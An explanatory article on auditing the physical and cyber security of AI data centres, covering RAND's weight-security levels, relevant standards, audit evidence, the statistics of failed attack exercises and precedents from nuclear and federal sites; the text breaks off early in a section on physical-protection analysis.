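# Auditing the physical security of AI data centres and the protection of model weights

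## Chips, model weights and the security levels claimed for data centres

An AI data centre is a building, or part of one, that houses the specialised processors on which companies train and run large AI models. A thief might want the processors themselves, known as AI chips, or the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The weights are stored in files that anyone with the right access can copy. The site's operator may claim that its security reaches a certain level. In a security audit, somebody else tries to find out whether that claim is true. The auditor may be a hired firm, a regulator or, under a treaty, another state.

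Companies and their home governments want to know whether spies or criminals could steal a model that was very expensive to train. Researchers who study possible international agreements on AI care about audits for another reason. A state that has promised to limit its AI development has to convince its rivals that its chips are where it says they are, and perhaps also that its most capable models have not leaked to someone outside the agreement.

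### Inside an AI data centre

AI chips sit in servers, which are mounted in racks in halls with unusually large power supplies and cooling systems. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the power draw of 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip of that period, at about 130 megawatts. They also note that the world has tens of thousands of data centres, probably only a small fraction of which contain AI chips.

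Storage servers hold the training data and the saved copies of models. An internal network connects the equipment, and its fastest links run between the AI chips because a large training run splits its work across thousands of them. Running a finished model takes dozens to the low hundreds of closely linked chips. A commercial site receives customers' requests and returns the model's answers over the internet, so its operator cannot protect it by disconnecting it.

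Security also depends on the people with access, including guards, technicians who replace failed parts, contractors who maintain the cooling and electrical systems, and engineers who may log in remotely. Many AI companies rent their computing from cloud providers, so the people who control physical access often work for a different company from those who control the weights. A claim about a site's security may therefore depend on the conduct of both companies' staff.

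### What model weights are

A large AI model consists of a very long list of numbers and a much shorter description of how to combine them, called the architecture. Training repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the model's outputs are good enough, and the final values are the weights. They are mostly stored in data centres, but Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, that some were still on researchers' own machines, including laptops.

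The number of weights (also called parameters) and the number of bytes each one takes up determine the size of a model's weight file.

file size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model with one trillion parameters takes up one terabyte (10¹² bytes) if each parameter is stored in one byte. It takes up two terabytes at two bytes each, and 500 gigabytes at half a byte, a more compressed format. A terabyte is a lot of data to send over a network unnoticed, but it fits on a pocket-sized drive.

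An operator with many customers also keeps many copies of a model's weights. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least thirteen of them to hold it, and the operator runs many such groups of chips side by side, each with a full set of weights.

The standard work on protecting model weights is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Sella Nevo and colleagues wrote for the American research organisation RAND (2024). They focused on weights because producing them is so expensive, citing training costs of 78 million dollars for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly 200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the finished weights avoids that expense, but still needs the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and chips to run the model. Nevo and colleagues estimated the cost of running it at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token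 is a word or part of a word). A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), makes the same point by comparing weights with research ideas. A thief must be able to afford to train a model before a stolen idea is worth anything, but can use stolen weights at once. The thief can also retrain the stolen model to remove any safety restrictions the developer built in.

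Exfiltration means getting a copy of the weights out of the place that protects them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. As of 2024, however, RAND counted at least one, and possibly two, permanent leaks of models that ranked among the best of their day. The absence of known thefts is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the national security experts whom Nevo and colleagues interviewed said that the great majority of the best-funded state operations they knew of had never become public.

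### RAND's five security levels

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and drew up a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is defined by the strongest attacker a system at that level should withstand. RAND calls the five attacker classes "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5, and describes each by its people, time, money and starting position.

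| Level | Attacker class | People and time | Budget for the operation | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person with limited professional expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No attack infrastructure, no access |
| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with far fewer resources | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; the insider has significant access |
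| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, plus state help such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, for years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

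The budget grows a millionfold from the first row to the last. Each class includes the abilities of the classes below it. The classes are points on a continuum, so a real attacker may fall between two of them.

For every level, RAND also lists the minimum measures a system would probably need. SL1 requires little more than a reputable cloud provider, control over who can reach sensitive files, and a log of who did. It should stop hobbyists and more experienced hackers who attack at random. SL2 requires good industry practice throughout, with weights stored only on servers, encryption keys kept in a proper management system, guards at the data centre, and a record of visitors. It should stop most professionals looking for an easy target. It does not cover insiders, although Nevo and colleagues call them one of the biggest risks for a system at this level.

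SL3 is the first level that covers insiders, along with criminal hacking groups and industrial spies. RAND groups a disgruntled researcher with a ten-person syndicate because defending against either costs about the same. The measures at this level start to interfere with work. Few people may access the weights, and they must use software that makes copying difficult. Staff sweep the premises for intruders and unauthorised devices. The operator also pays for an attack exercise, in which an elite outside team with inside knowledge of the design tries to break in to test the defences.

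At SL4 the opponent is a state's intelligence service carrying out a routine operation. The leading cyber powers can each run more than a hundred such operations a year. At this level, Nevo and colleagues no longer trust software or general-purpose hardware to protect the critical points and want dedicated devices to do it instead. Their list includes a hardware cap on how much data can leave the weight store in a given time (an outflow limit) and trusted execution environments, which are parts of a processor that keep code and data hidden from the rest of the machine and even from its administrators.

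SL5 is meant to withstand the handful of operations that the most capable states care about most. Outside production use, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection, and nobody enters the room unsupervised. SL3 calls for two independent layers of defence, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight. In 2024 RAND concluded that "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible", and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) explains that a cross-industry group has since set out to make it possible by 2028 or 2029.

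The definitions also require less certainty at the highest level. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, or most of them, while a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of the operations against it. Read literally, an operator's claim to have reached SL5 therefore means only that it is plausible that the system would thwart most of those operations.

Behind the measures is a catalogue of 38 attack routes, which RAND sorts into nine groups:

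- running unauthorised code (4 routes)
- compromising existing passwords and other credentials (4)
- undermining the access control system itself (4)
- bypassing the main security system altogether (3)
- attacks specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers (5)
- unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps and leaked electromagnetic signals (3)
- unauthorised physical access (7)
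- attacks through suppliers (3)
- human intelligence, from bribery to planting a job candidate (5)

Experts scored the feasibility of each route from 1 to 5 for each attacker class. Each measure against a route then went into the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on that route. Eight of the routes are probably infeasible for the first three classes but feasible for the two classes of state attacker, so a company that worries only about criminals may never have considered them.

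The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but they disagreed sharply about SL4 and SL5. Some held that the SL3 measures would already be enough against any attacker, while others held that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Two competent people could therefore know all the same facts about a site and still disagree about its level.

People use the scale anyway, largely because it gives companies and governments a shared vocabulary. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), for example, presents its technique as a way to move a system from SL3 to SL4. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and working towards SL3, perhaps with some SL4 measures at the most advanced. She stressed that this was her own guess and that nobody had stated it publicly.

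### Using a weight-security scale for chips

Nevo and colleagues limited their study to the theft, copying or mimicry of the weights of leading models. They did not cover hardware theft, or even closely related assets such as training data and source code. Anyone who describes a data centre's "level" of protection against chip theft is therefore using a scale designed for protecting weights.

Parts of RAND's framework for protecting model weights also apply to chips. A data centre's chips are secure against an OC3 attacker if ten professionals with a million dollars, or one insider, would probably fail to get them out of the building. The list of security measures is much less applicable. Key management doesn't prevent the theft of a server, and a password matters to a chip thief mainly if it opens a door. Only seven of the 38 attack routes are about physical access, though a chip thief could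 also bribe or plant an employee. The attacker classes also fit imperfectly. RAND describes the people in OC1 to OC3 by their skill in information security, and includes physical operations among the professions only from OC4 upwards. A gang that is skilled at warehouse theft but knows nothing about computers has no obvious place on the scale.

RAND's later work suggests how the levels could be properly extended. To define levels for protecting research ideas, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the five attacker classes and most of the attack routes, added six routes that apply particularly to ideas, and supplemented the measures for weights with further ones. They renamed the 2024 levels "weight SLs" to distinguish the two sets. An operator could then be at level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its ideas. Similarly, a site could have different levels for weights and chips, so an auditor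 given a single level should ask which asset it refers to.

### The claim that weight security is harder to verify

Scher and Thiergart wrote their report in November 2024 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Thiergart also leads the SL5 effort mentioned above. The report catalogues ways states could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement, and they suggest reading it as an answer to how the United States and China might verify a bilateral deal. They assume that the cheating state has physical access to the chips and belongs to OC5, RAND's most capable class of attacker.

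Their first task is to keep track of where AI chips are. In the low-tech approach, states declare their data centres and register the chips in them, and inspectors then visit and check a random sample. One of the four checks they list under physical inspections is "Audit data center security", which they explain as checking "that the data center is at the security level claimed". The only earlier work they cite for this check is RAND's 2024 report, so they presumably mean its levels, SL1 to SL5.

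In a one-sentence note to this entry, they write that an auditor may find it easy to confirm that a site can keep thieves away from its chips, but harder to confirm "the much higher level of security needed to secure model weights". They do not argue for this contrast in the note. It combines two claims, that weights need much more security than chips and that the higher level is harder to check, and the second does not follow from the first. A bank vault is far more secure than a garden shed, but it is not obviously harder for an inspector to assess.

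Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of the security audit "Medium" and expect it to take one to four years. They rate three other tasks "High" and expect each to take less than a year: counting chips against their identifiers, checking that nobody has tampered with the chips, and securing data centres against chip theft. For the last of these, they think existing security may already suffice if states cooperate. By their estimates, then, protecting chips from theft is easier than auditing a site's security in general, most likely because the audit also covers model weights. But the audit has a single rating for both chips and weights, which doesn't show how much of the one to four years is due to the weights.

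"High" means that Scher and Thiergart know of no major technological hurdle. "Medium" means that some innovation is necessary, which fewer than 200 experts could probably manage in a year. The times cover design and implementation, and they assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart call these assumptions very optimistic. They have low confidence in most of the estimates, which they made quickly and without thorough analysis.

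MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the report lists auditing security among the things inspectors could do on a site visit, and describes such visits as possible "almost immediately with current technology". That is hard to reconcile with the estimate of one to four years. However, the summary mentions audits only in connection with tracking chips, and the two statements are compatible if it is referring to audits of protection against chip theft.

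## What makes a claimed security level checkable

An operator who says that a data centre has reached SL4 could mean either that the measures RAND lists for SL4 are in place, or that a state intelligence service on a routine operation would probably fail to get the weights. The first is a claim about controls and the second is a claim about an outcome. Security practitioners use "controls" to mean individual safeguards, such as locked doors, background checks or a rule that two people must approve a transfer.

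RAND defined each security level by an outcome and then loosely estimated which controls would produce it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, describes the listed systems as ones that "roughly achieve" each level.

### From controls to outcomes

An auditor can settle a claim about controls directly. Either there are interlocking doors at the entrance or there aren't, and the list of people who can read the weights has twelve names on it or four hundred. A claim about an outcome concerns something that mostly hasn't happened yet, a capable attacker trying to get in. The auditor has to infer it, and the inference takes several steps:

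1. The controls on the list are present.
2. They work, including at night and with the staff who are normally on duty.
3. They keep working after the auditor has left.
4. The list covers every route that the attacker might take.
5. Together, the controls are strong enough to stop an attacker with the stated people, money and time.

Suppose an operator says that no single employee could steal the weights, because copying them requires two people's approval. An auditor can read the rule, check the software setting that enforces it, and try to make a copy with only one approval. If the attempt fails, the control is working. Logs from the past year give some indication of whether it works consistently. But the auditor still doesn't know whether a forgotten backup server holds another copy that the rule doesn't cover, or whether one employee could trick a colleague into approving the transfer.

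A more thorough inspection might find the backup server. But a tour of the building reveals little about how easily an employee could be tricked, because that depends on the staff and the attacker's skill. The disagreement among RAND's experts about SL4 and SL5 concerned the last two steps.

A site can also lack recommended controls without being less secure. For example, a site with no outside network connection may not need half the recommended protections against remote login, but an auditor with a checklist would mark it down for lacking them. Many standards therefore let an operator substitute a different safeguard if it does the same job. Somebody then has to judge whether it does, so the audit again depends on a debatable judgement about outcomes.

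A claimed outcome is much easier to disprove than to establish, because one unguarded route to the weights refutes it, however many other controls work properly.

### The standards in late 2026

An auditor needs an agreed list of controls to check. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres and argued that one would let companies "credibly signal" their security to investors, insurers and customers. Several groups have since started to write one, but the only finished standards are still general ones.

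ISO/IEC 27001 is the international standard for how an organisation manages information security. The organisation assesses its own risks, chooses controls to deal with them, and justifies leaving out any of the 93 controls listed in the standard's annex. An outside body then audits the process and issues a certificate. The certificate is good evidence that a company has a working system for choosing and maintaining controls, but it does not specify which attackers those controls should stop, and it may cover only one office or one service.

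For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines a company's controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The company's managers write the description of the system and its controls. In a Type 1 report, the accountants give an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, they also test whether the controls operated over a period, often six or twelve months, so a Type 2 report partly covers the third step above.

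SP 800-53, published by the American standards agency NIST, is a catalogue of more than a thousand controls and refinements of controls. US federal agencies have to use it, and many companies choose to. A lot of its entries contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. The one on two-person approval, for example, requires the organisation to "enforce dual authorization for" actions that the organisation lists. One operator might list any copying of the weights and another only the deletion of accounts, and both would satisfy the control. An auditor therefore needs the filled-in version and has to judge whether the operator's choices are sensible.

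The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared these three standards and several others with the needs of sites that train leading AI models. It treats the gaps as common to the group and doesn't score each standard. Most of the standards assume that the important traffic crosses the edge of the network, where a firewall can inspect it. In a training cluster, the heaviest traffic runs between the chips over links that have no inspection points, and monitoring tools made for office networks may not keep up with the volume.

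Some of the gaps could expose the weights to theft. Long training runs regularly save checkpoints so that they can resume after a failure, and each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, existing standards don't sufficiently cover access to the systems that store these checkpoints. Outside classified settings, data-centre standards also don't usually recommend enough protection against emanations, the electromagnetic signals that leak from equipment and that a well-equipped spy can read. A site could pass an audit against any of these standards and still have both weaknesses.

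The Foundation thinks the existing standards work well in the environments they were designed for. It complains, however, that operators of AI sites must either treat their sites like ordinary data centres or improvise their own controls, without a "consistent, proven basis for assurance". It recommends taking the strictest set of controls from SP 800-53 and writing an overlay, a supplement that adapts them to a particular setting. The analysis covers only sites with a single owner and a single tenant. Rented cloud capacity would add further gaps.

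### The SL5 draft and the rules for secure rooms

The SL5 draft is an overlay of this kind. In it, Thiergart and colleagues supplement 43 controls from ten SP 800-53 families, including access control, personnel security and supply-chain risk. They reproduce NIST's wording, fill in some of the blanks and add guidance for defending against the most capable states. The SL5 Task Force (2026), the group behind the draft, updated it on 4 June 2026 but left it at version 0.1.

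For the building, Thiergart and colleagues borrow from Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), the American rules for rooms used to handle the most sensitive intelligence material. Every machine with a network path to protected information must be inside a "Red Zone", an enclosure with continuous walls, floor and ceiling and normally no windows. Only specially vetted staff may enter without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times.

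Many of these requirements are easy to check. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes where sensitive material lies open and within 15 minutes where staff lock it in approved containers, so an auditor can set off an alarm and time them. Racks that run the most sensitive models need shielding that weakens leaked signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, across a stated range of frequencies, and an engineer can measure the reduction with an antenna. The draft also requires the operator to test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery, for example to confirm that they reject unsigned firmware (the built-in software that controls a device).

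Other requirements are more open to interpretation, so two auditors could easily check different things. Software that touches the weights must undergo testing "appropriate to the nation-state threat model", and operators should use several suppliers "where feasible". Which ICD 705 rules apply depends on whether the operator is worried only about theft of weights and encryption keys or also about sabotage and theft of research ideas.

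An operator could also meet every requirement in the draft and still be vulnerable to the attackers SL5 is meant to stop. Thiergart and colleagues require operators to screen all incoming data for material designed to corrupt or manipulate AI models, but concede that the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated adversaries. They also call private background checks "inherently limited" and leave open whether a company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

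Passing all 43 controls would not amount to SL5, even on the draft's own terms, because the draft is incomplete. It starts with measures that take years to prepare, such as construction and chip design, and the plan is to add the rest from existing standards for classified systems.

In the American government's system, an official from an intelligence agency accredits a secure room, whereas the SL5 draft gives that job to the company's chief security officer or site security manager. That may be the only practical choice for a private standard, but it means the company certifies its own building. An outside auditor would have to redo much of the work, or at least find out how free the company's official was to refuse accreditation.

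### NIST's draft and RAND's SL3 standard

NIST is working on its own guidance. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239; Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) divides the computing side of an AI data centre into four zones: AI chips, storage, outside access and management. It analyses the threats to these zones and makes basic recommendations. It leaves out the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the staff and the supply chain, which a related project is to cover, so it has almost nothing for an auditor concerned with chip theft. Even for weights, it has no list of requirements that a site could pass or fail.

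Guo and Tomlinson published the draft on 27 July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. No final version appears to have followed. They conclude, much as IAPS did, that the field lacks established standards and guidelines written for AI data centres.

RAND has also been developing a standard for SL3, the level that covers insiders and criminal groups. NIST (2026) listed a talk on it in the programme of a workshop on 22 and 23 July, alongside talks on the SL5 draft, a framework for a NIST data-centre standard, and "AI705", an adaptation of ICD 705 to AI sites. Unfortunately, RAND does not seem to have published the text, and most companies that want to claim a level in the next year or two will want SL3.

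For now, an operator and an auditor have to agree on their own criteria before the audit starts. They would need to write down which asset the claim covers, which attacker it assumes, where the protected area begins and ends, which controls the operator relies on, and how the operator has interpreted whatever the security level's definition leaves open. An auditor cannot check the claim "This site is at SL3", but could come much closer to checking the claim "Ten professional criminals with a million dollars would probably fail to copy the weights from this hall, because of the following forty controls".

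### Documents and interviews

NIST's guide to assessing SP 800-53 controls gives auditors three methods: examine, interview and test. For a data centre, it is more useful to rank the evidence by how close it comes to a real attack, from documents and interviews (furthest) through inspection to attack exercises (closest).

Documents include policies, access lists, training records, visitor logs and maintenance reports. They are easy to collect, they cover long periods, and for some controls, such as background checks, they are the only evidence available. Their weakness is that the audited company writes most of them. Under the guidance for the first control in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers*, auditors confirm that the company has policies for model assurance and keeps them under version control. That is a sensible place to begin, but it doesn't show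 whether staff follow the policies.

A case that the US Justice Department settled in March 2025 shows how inaccurate a compliance report can be. MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, had to score itself against SP 800-171, a set of NIST requirements for companies that hold sensitive government information. In January 2021 it reported a score of 104, on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired told it that the true score was −142. The company did not correct its report until June 2023, some months after receiving a subpoena, and it paid $4.6 million to settle.

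The controls in that case were ordinary, and a competent outsider could tell they were missing. The error lasted two and a half years because the government relied on the company's own number. The case is weak evidence about audits by independent firms, which exist partly to prevent such errors. But it shows that a precise-looking score can be almost worthless if nobody checks it, and the same would be true of a security level.

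Interviews help auditors find where practice differs from policy, especially if they talk to the technician who replaces broken servers at night as well as the manager who wrote the procedure. Staff may mention, for example, that people prop a door open in summer. But people rehearse for audits, and an employee who plans to steal something won't say so.

### Inspection

In an inspection, the auditor examines and tests the site and its equipment, for example by opening doors, reading settings, counting accounts, measuring shielding and setting off alarms. This gives the best evidence that controls are present and working, but it misses whatever the auditor can't see, which is a great deal in an AI data centre.

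Every server has an extra processor that lets administrators restart and update it remotely, even when the main system is off. Guo and Tomlinson count tampering with the firmware on such components among the most significant threats to AI data centres. Malicious firmware runs beneath the operating system and can survive a complete reinstallation or a replaced disk, so an inspector who examines only the operating system will find nothing wrong. According to IAPS, chip designs are also secret, which makes it hard for independent researchers to study how much information today's AI chips leak through their power use or radio emissions. An inspector may therefore have no published evidence against which to check claims about such leaks.

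Traditional audits are also limited because they rely on "point-in-time snapshots", as Guo and Tomlinson put it, while an AI data centre changes constantly. Models are updated often, data moves between storage systems, and at the largest sites hardware fails every day and sometimes every hour. Each repair may bring a person and a new component into the protected area. The configuration an inspector approves could therefore be quite different two months later.

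Guo and Tomlinson propose verification by design, in which the operator builds testing, monitoring and compliance checks into the site from the start so that users and others can follow its condition continuously. This would help most in checking whether controls keep working. However, the auditor would then have to trust the monitoring system, which anyone breaking into the site would also have reason to compromise. Such a system is also much easier to include in a new building than to add to an old one.

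### Attack exercises

An attack exercise comes closest to testing whether the defences stop an attacker. The exercise team may find a route nobody had listed, or discover that two sound controls fail in combination. The exercise also tests the guards and administrators under realistic conditions.

The main limitation of a red-team exercise is that the team is weaker than the attacker it imitates. It has weeks to work, while a state has years, and it is not allowed to blackmail an employee, threaten someone's family or bribe staff at a chip factory. An exercise can therefore only partly imitate most attacks through staff or suppliers. The operator usually also puts some systems off limits, because interrupting a training run is expensive.

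Auditors partly make up for this by giving the team a head start. Instead of spending six months trying to recruit an insider, the team starts with an ordinary employee's account and pass, and tests how far an insider could get. The auditor then has to judge separately how hard it would have been to obtain the account and pass, so part of the outcome claim is still an inference.

### What a run of failed attacks proves

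Suppose that an exercise team attacks a site several times and fails every time. How confident should the auditor be? Let *p* be the attacker's chance of success in one attempt, and suppose that the attempts are independent and equally difficult. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance has fallen to 5 per cent. With any higher value, the observed run of failures would have been less likely than that. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

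upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 attempts this is 1 − 0.05^(0.05), or about 0.14, so 20 failures in a row are still compatible with an attacker who succeeds about one time in seven.

| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on the chance of success per attempt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Dividing three by the number of attempts gives a rough upper bound, and the true chance may be far lower. The exercise alone doesn't establish that it is lower, though an auditor who has also studied the design may have good reason to think so.

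Whether 14 per cent is good enough depends on the claim. If "likely" in RAND's definitions of SL1 to SL4 means more often than not, five failed attempts would be enough, because they put the bound below one half. But real attackers can try more than once, and they need to copy the weights only once. If each attempt has a 14 per cent chance of success, five independent attempts would have a 53 per cent chance of at least one success.

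The cost of realistic attempts is a bigger obstacle than the arithmetic. Twenty faithful imitations of an OC4 operation would take 2,000 person-years and up to 200 million dollars. At OC5, they could cost up to 20 billion dollars. Nobody is going to do this, so every affordable exercise at these levels is scaled down, and the formula bounds only the scaled-down attacker's chance of success.

The assumption that attempts are independent is also doubtful. Twenty attempts by the same team with the same tools are closer to one attempt repeated than to twenty independent ones, and the guards may be more alert after the first few. If an attack succeeds and the operator repairs the fault, the site has changed, so strictly speaking the count of attempts starts again from zero.

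An alternative is to build a site that is simple enough to reason about. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) lists as a lesson for security practitioners that adding controls to general-purpose systems "has limited upside". RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) develops a design for sites that only run finished models. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, uses devices that physically let data pass in one direction only, and relies on formal verification, a mathematical proof that a component's design obeys a stated rule. Such a proof covers every input that the rule describes, whereas twenty attacks test twenty ways in.

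The RAND paper describes this as an SL5 facility that operators could build today with proven technology, whereas in 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach. The site would have to accept fixed software, very limited connections and restricted physical access, so the paper recommends it mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The proof is unlikely to cover risks such as a bribed technician, and an auditor would still have to check that the installed devices match the proven design and that the proof's assumptions hold in the building.

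### Nuclear sites and federal buildings

Security inspectors have decades of experience with guarded buildings, including some embarrassing failures. The Y-12 complex in Tennessee stores much of the United States' highly enriched uranium. Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through several fences and reached the outer wall of the storage building. They hung banners, painted slogans and hammered on the wall before a guard stopped them.

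Y-12 had fences, sensors, cameras and armed guards, the usual means of detecting, delaying and confronting an intruder. The sensors raised alarms, but the Energy Department's inspector general found that guards responded badly, partly because false alarms were so common, and that important cameras had been out of order for months. Guards who heard the hammering took it for maintenance work. Neither the contractor's self-assessment system nor the government's oversight had dealt with the warning signs.

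An auditor with a list of required equipment could have found most of it in place that week. Testing the equipment would have revealed that cameras weren't working, and testing how guards responded to an unannounced alarm at four in the morning would probably have revealed the other failures. The three activists were amateurs with bolt cutters, yet they reached a wall at a site whose defenders were supposed to stop a trained and armed team. They never got inside and weren't trying to steal anything, so the incident doesn't show that thieves could have taken uranium.

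Y-12 also shows how advance knowledge can make tests unreliable. In 2004 the inspector general reported that guards had seen computer simulations of the planned attacks before a 2003 security exercise. Past and present guards described similar practices going back to the 1980s, such as learning beforehand which building the mock attackers would target. A few weeks after the 2012 break-in, an inspector found a copy of a security knowledge test, with the answers, in a guard's patrol car. An auditor could have concluded from a good result in any of these tests mainly that the guards had prepared for it.

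Covert tests avoid this problem because the guards don't know that a test is under way. In 2009 investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, carried bomb components past the guards at all ten of the high-security federal buildings they tested. Applied in reverse, the formula above gives a 95 per cent lower bound of 74 per cent on the chance of success, at least for buildings like these. In 2024 GAO reported on 27 further tests, in which guards missed items such as a baton and pepper spray about half the time.

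These guards were on duty and had a contract that told them what to look for, so the control was present. The tests are so informative because they are easy to repeat. One person with a bag can make dozens of attempts, at different entrances and on different shifts, until the results are statistically meaningful. A data-centre auditor could test the front desk, the loading bay or the search of people leaving the hall in the same way. This would give a well-supported estimate for one control, which the auditor would still have to combine with estimates for others to reach a conclusion about the whole site.

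For a whole site, the closest precedent is the programme of mock attacks run by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the regulator of American nuclear power plants. Since 2005 federal law has required these "force-on-force" exercises at each plant at least once every three years. A team with laser-equipped weapons tries to reach and "destroy" enough equipment to cause a serious accident, while the plant's guards try to stop it. The NRC specifies the attackers' numbers, weapons and skills in a document called the design basis threat, which serves the same purpose as RAND's attacker classes. If three such attacks fail at a plant, the upper bound on the attackers' chance of success is 63 per cent. The NRC therefore uses the exercises mainly to find weaknesses, alongside its regular inspections, and expects the plant to fix or compensate for serious ones before the inspectors leave.

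Getting deficiencies fixed depends on the legal powers of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A RAND study of compliance regimes in the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries counted verification as one of four foundations of such a regime, along with capable institutions, security requirements and enforcement. An auditor of an AI data centre currently has no comparable regulator to call on and can do only what the contract with the operator allows.

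The NRC's exercises also show how the design of an exercise affects its result. In 2003 GAO criticised an earlier version of the programme because plants had added guards or barriers for the occasion, the mock attackers had no training in terrorist tactics, and some of the weapons were unrealistic. When the industry improved the attacking team the following year, it hired Wackenhut, a security company that also supplied the guards at many of the plants, so its attackers would sometimes be testing their own colleagues. Someone reading an attack exercise report from an AI data centre should likewise check who chose and paid the attackers, how much notice the site had, whether the usual shift was on duty, and which routes were off limits.

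## Checking that chips cannot be stolen

Anyone who steals chips, whether a burglar or an employee, has to carry them out of the building. The operator wants to prevent this as much as the auditor does, so the two can test the defences together. Detecting an operator that secretly moves its own chips requires different checks.

### Why chips are awkward to steal in bulk

Nvidia's NVL72, a common rack in new AI data centres since 2025, holds 72 AI chips, weighs about 1.36 tonnes and costs roughly three million dollars. That is a little over $2,000 a kilogram, far less than gold. A thief who wanted 10,000 chips, enough for a fairly large training run, would have to disconnect 139 racks from their power and cooling and drive away about 190 tonnes of equipment.

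Smaller thefts are much more practical. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for monitoring AI training, notes that AI chips generally sit in servers that are easy to remove. An eight-chip server of the generation before the NVL72 weighs about 130 kilograms, so two people with a trolley can move it. US prosecutors allege that a Californian dealer ordered 27 export-restricted servers for about $7.6 million in 2023 or 2024, or about $280,000 each (Kovar, 2026, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*). At that price, four servers in a van would be worth more than $1 million.

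Thieves would have trouble hiding the removal of a server from a rack. Once unplugged, the server stops responding to the operator's monitoring software, any job running on it stops or restarts, and the rack has an empty slot. At the largest sites, however, some hardware fails every day, so staff may at first assume that a missing server is broken. Chips on a pallet or in a spare-parts store produce none of these signs because they are not yet in use. An auditor with only one day at a site might do better to spend it in the loading bay and storeroom than in the data hall.

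### Choosing the attacker

The standard method for assessing physical protection comes from nuclear sites. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) describes an early version that estimates the chance of guards interrupting an intruder in time and is simple enough to run on a programmable pocket calculator. *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (Matter, 2007) explains a later version, which Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, taught on an international training course.

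The auditor first needs a design basis threat, which describes the attackers that the site must withstand. Like the one the NRC writes for its mock attacks, it should cover their tools and vehicles, their knowledge of the site and any help from staff. Without it, nobody can say whether a door is strong enough or whether there are enough guards. According to Matter, every design basis threat includes an insider, and analysts consider that person both acting alone and working with an outside group.

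No regulator specifies which attackers an AI data centre must be able to stop, so the auditor and the operator have to agree on that themselves. They could start with RAND's third attacker class, the ten professionals or lone insider that SL3 is meant to stop. But RAND was thinking of computer skills, and a head of security would also want to know whether the attackers are armed, whether they have a lorry, and what tools they would bring to get through a steel door.

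In their roadmap for an AI data centre facing a hostile state, Comer and Young start with the losses that the owner cannot accept, rather than with an attacker. They then work out design constraints that would prevent those losses, including limits on how material moves through the site and where people may be present. For chips, one such constraint might be that no server leaves the hall without a matching repair or transfer record. A rule like this applies to every attacker, including those that nobody thought of. This is probably the better way to design a site, but an auditor checking a claimed security level still has to consider a particular kind of attacker, because RAND defines each level by one.

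### Detection, delay and response

The next step is to map the ways into the site. On the Sandia course, analysts draw a site as a series of nested areas separated by layers of protection. At a data centre, the areas might be the street, the fenced grounds, the building, the data hall and the rack. Each layer contains several elements, such as a gate, a door or a stretch of wall. Each element has some chance of detecting an intruder and takes some time to get through.

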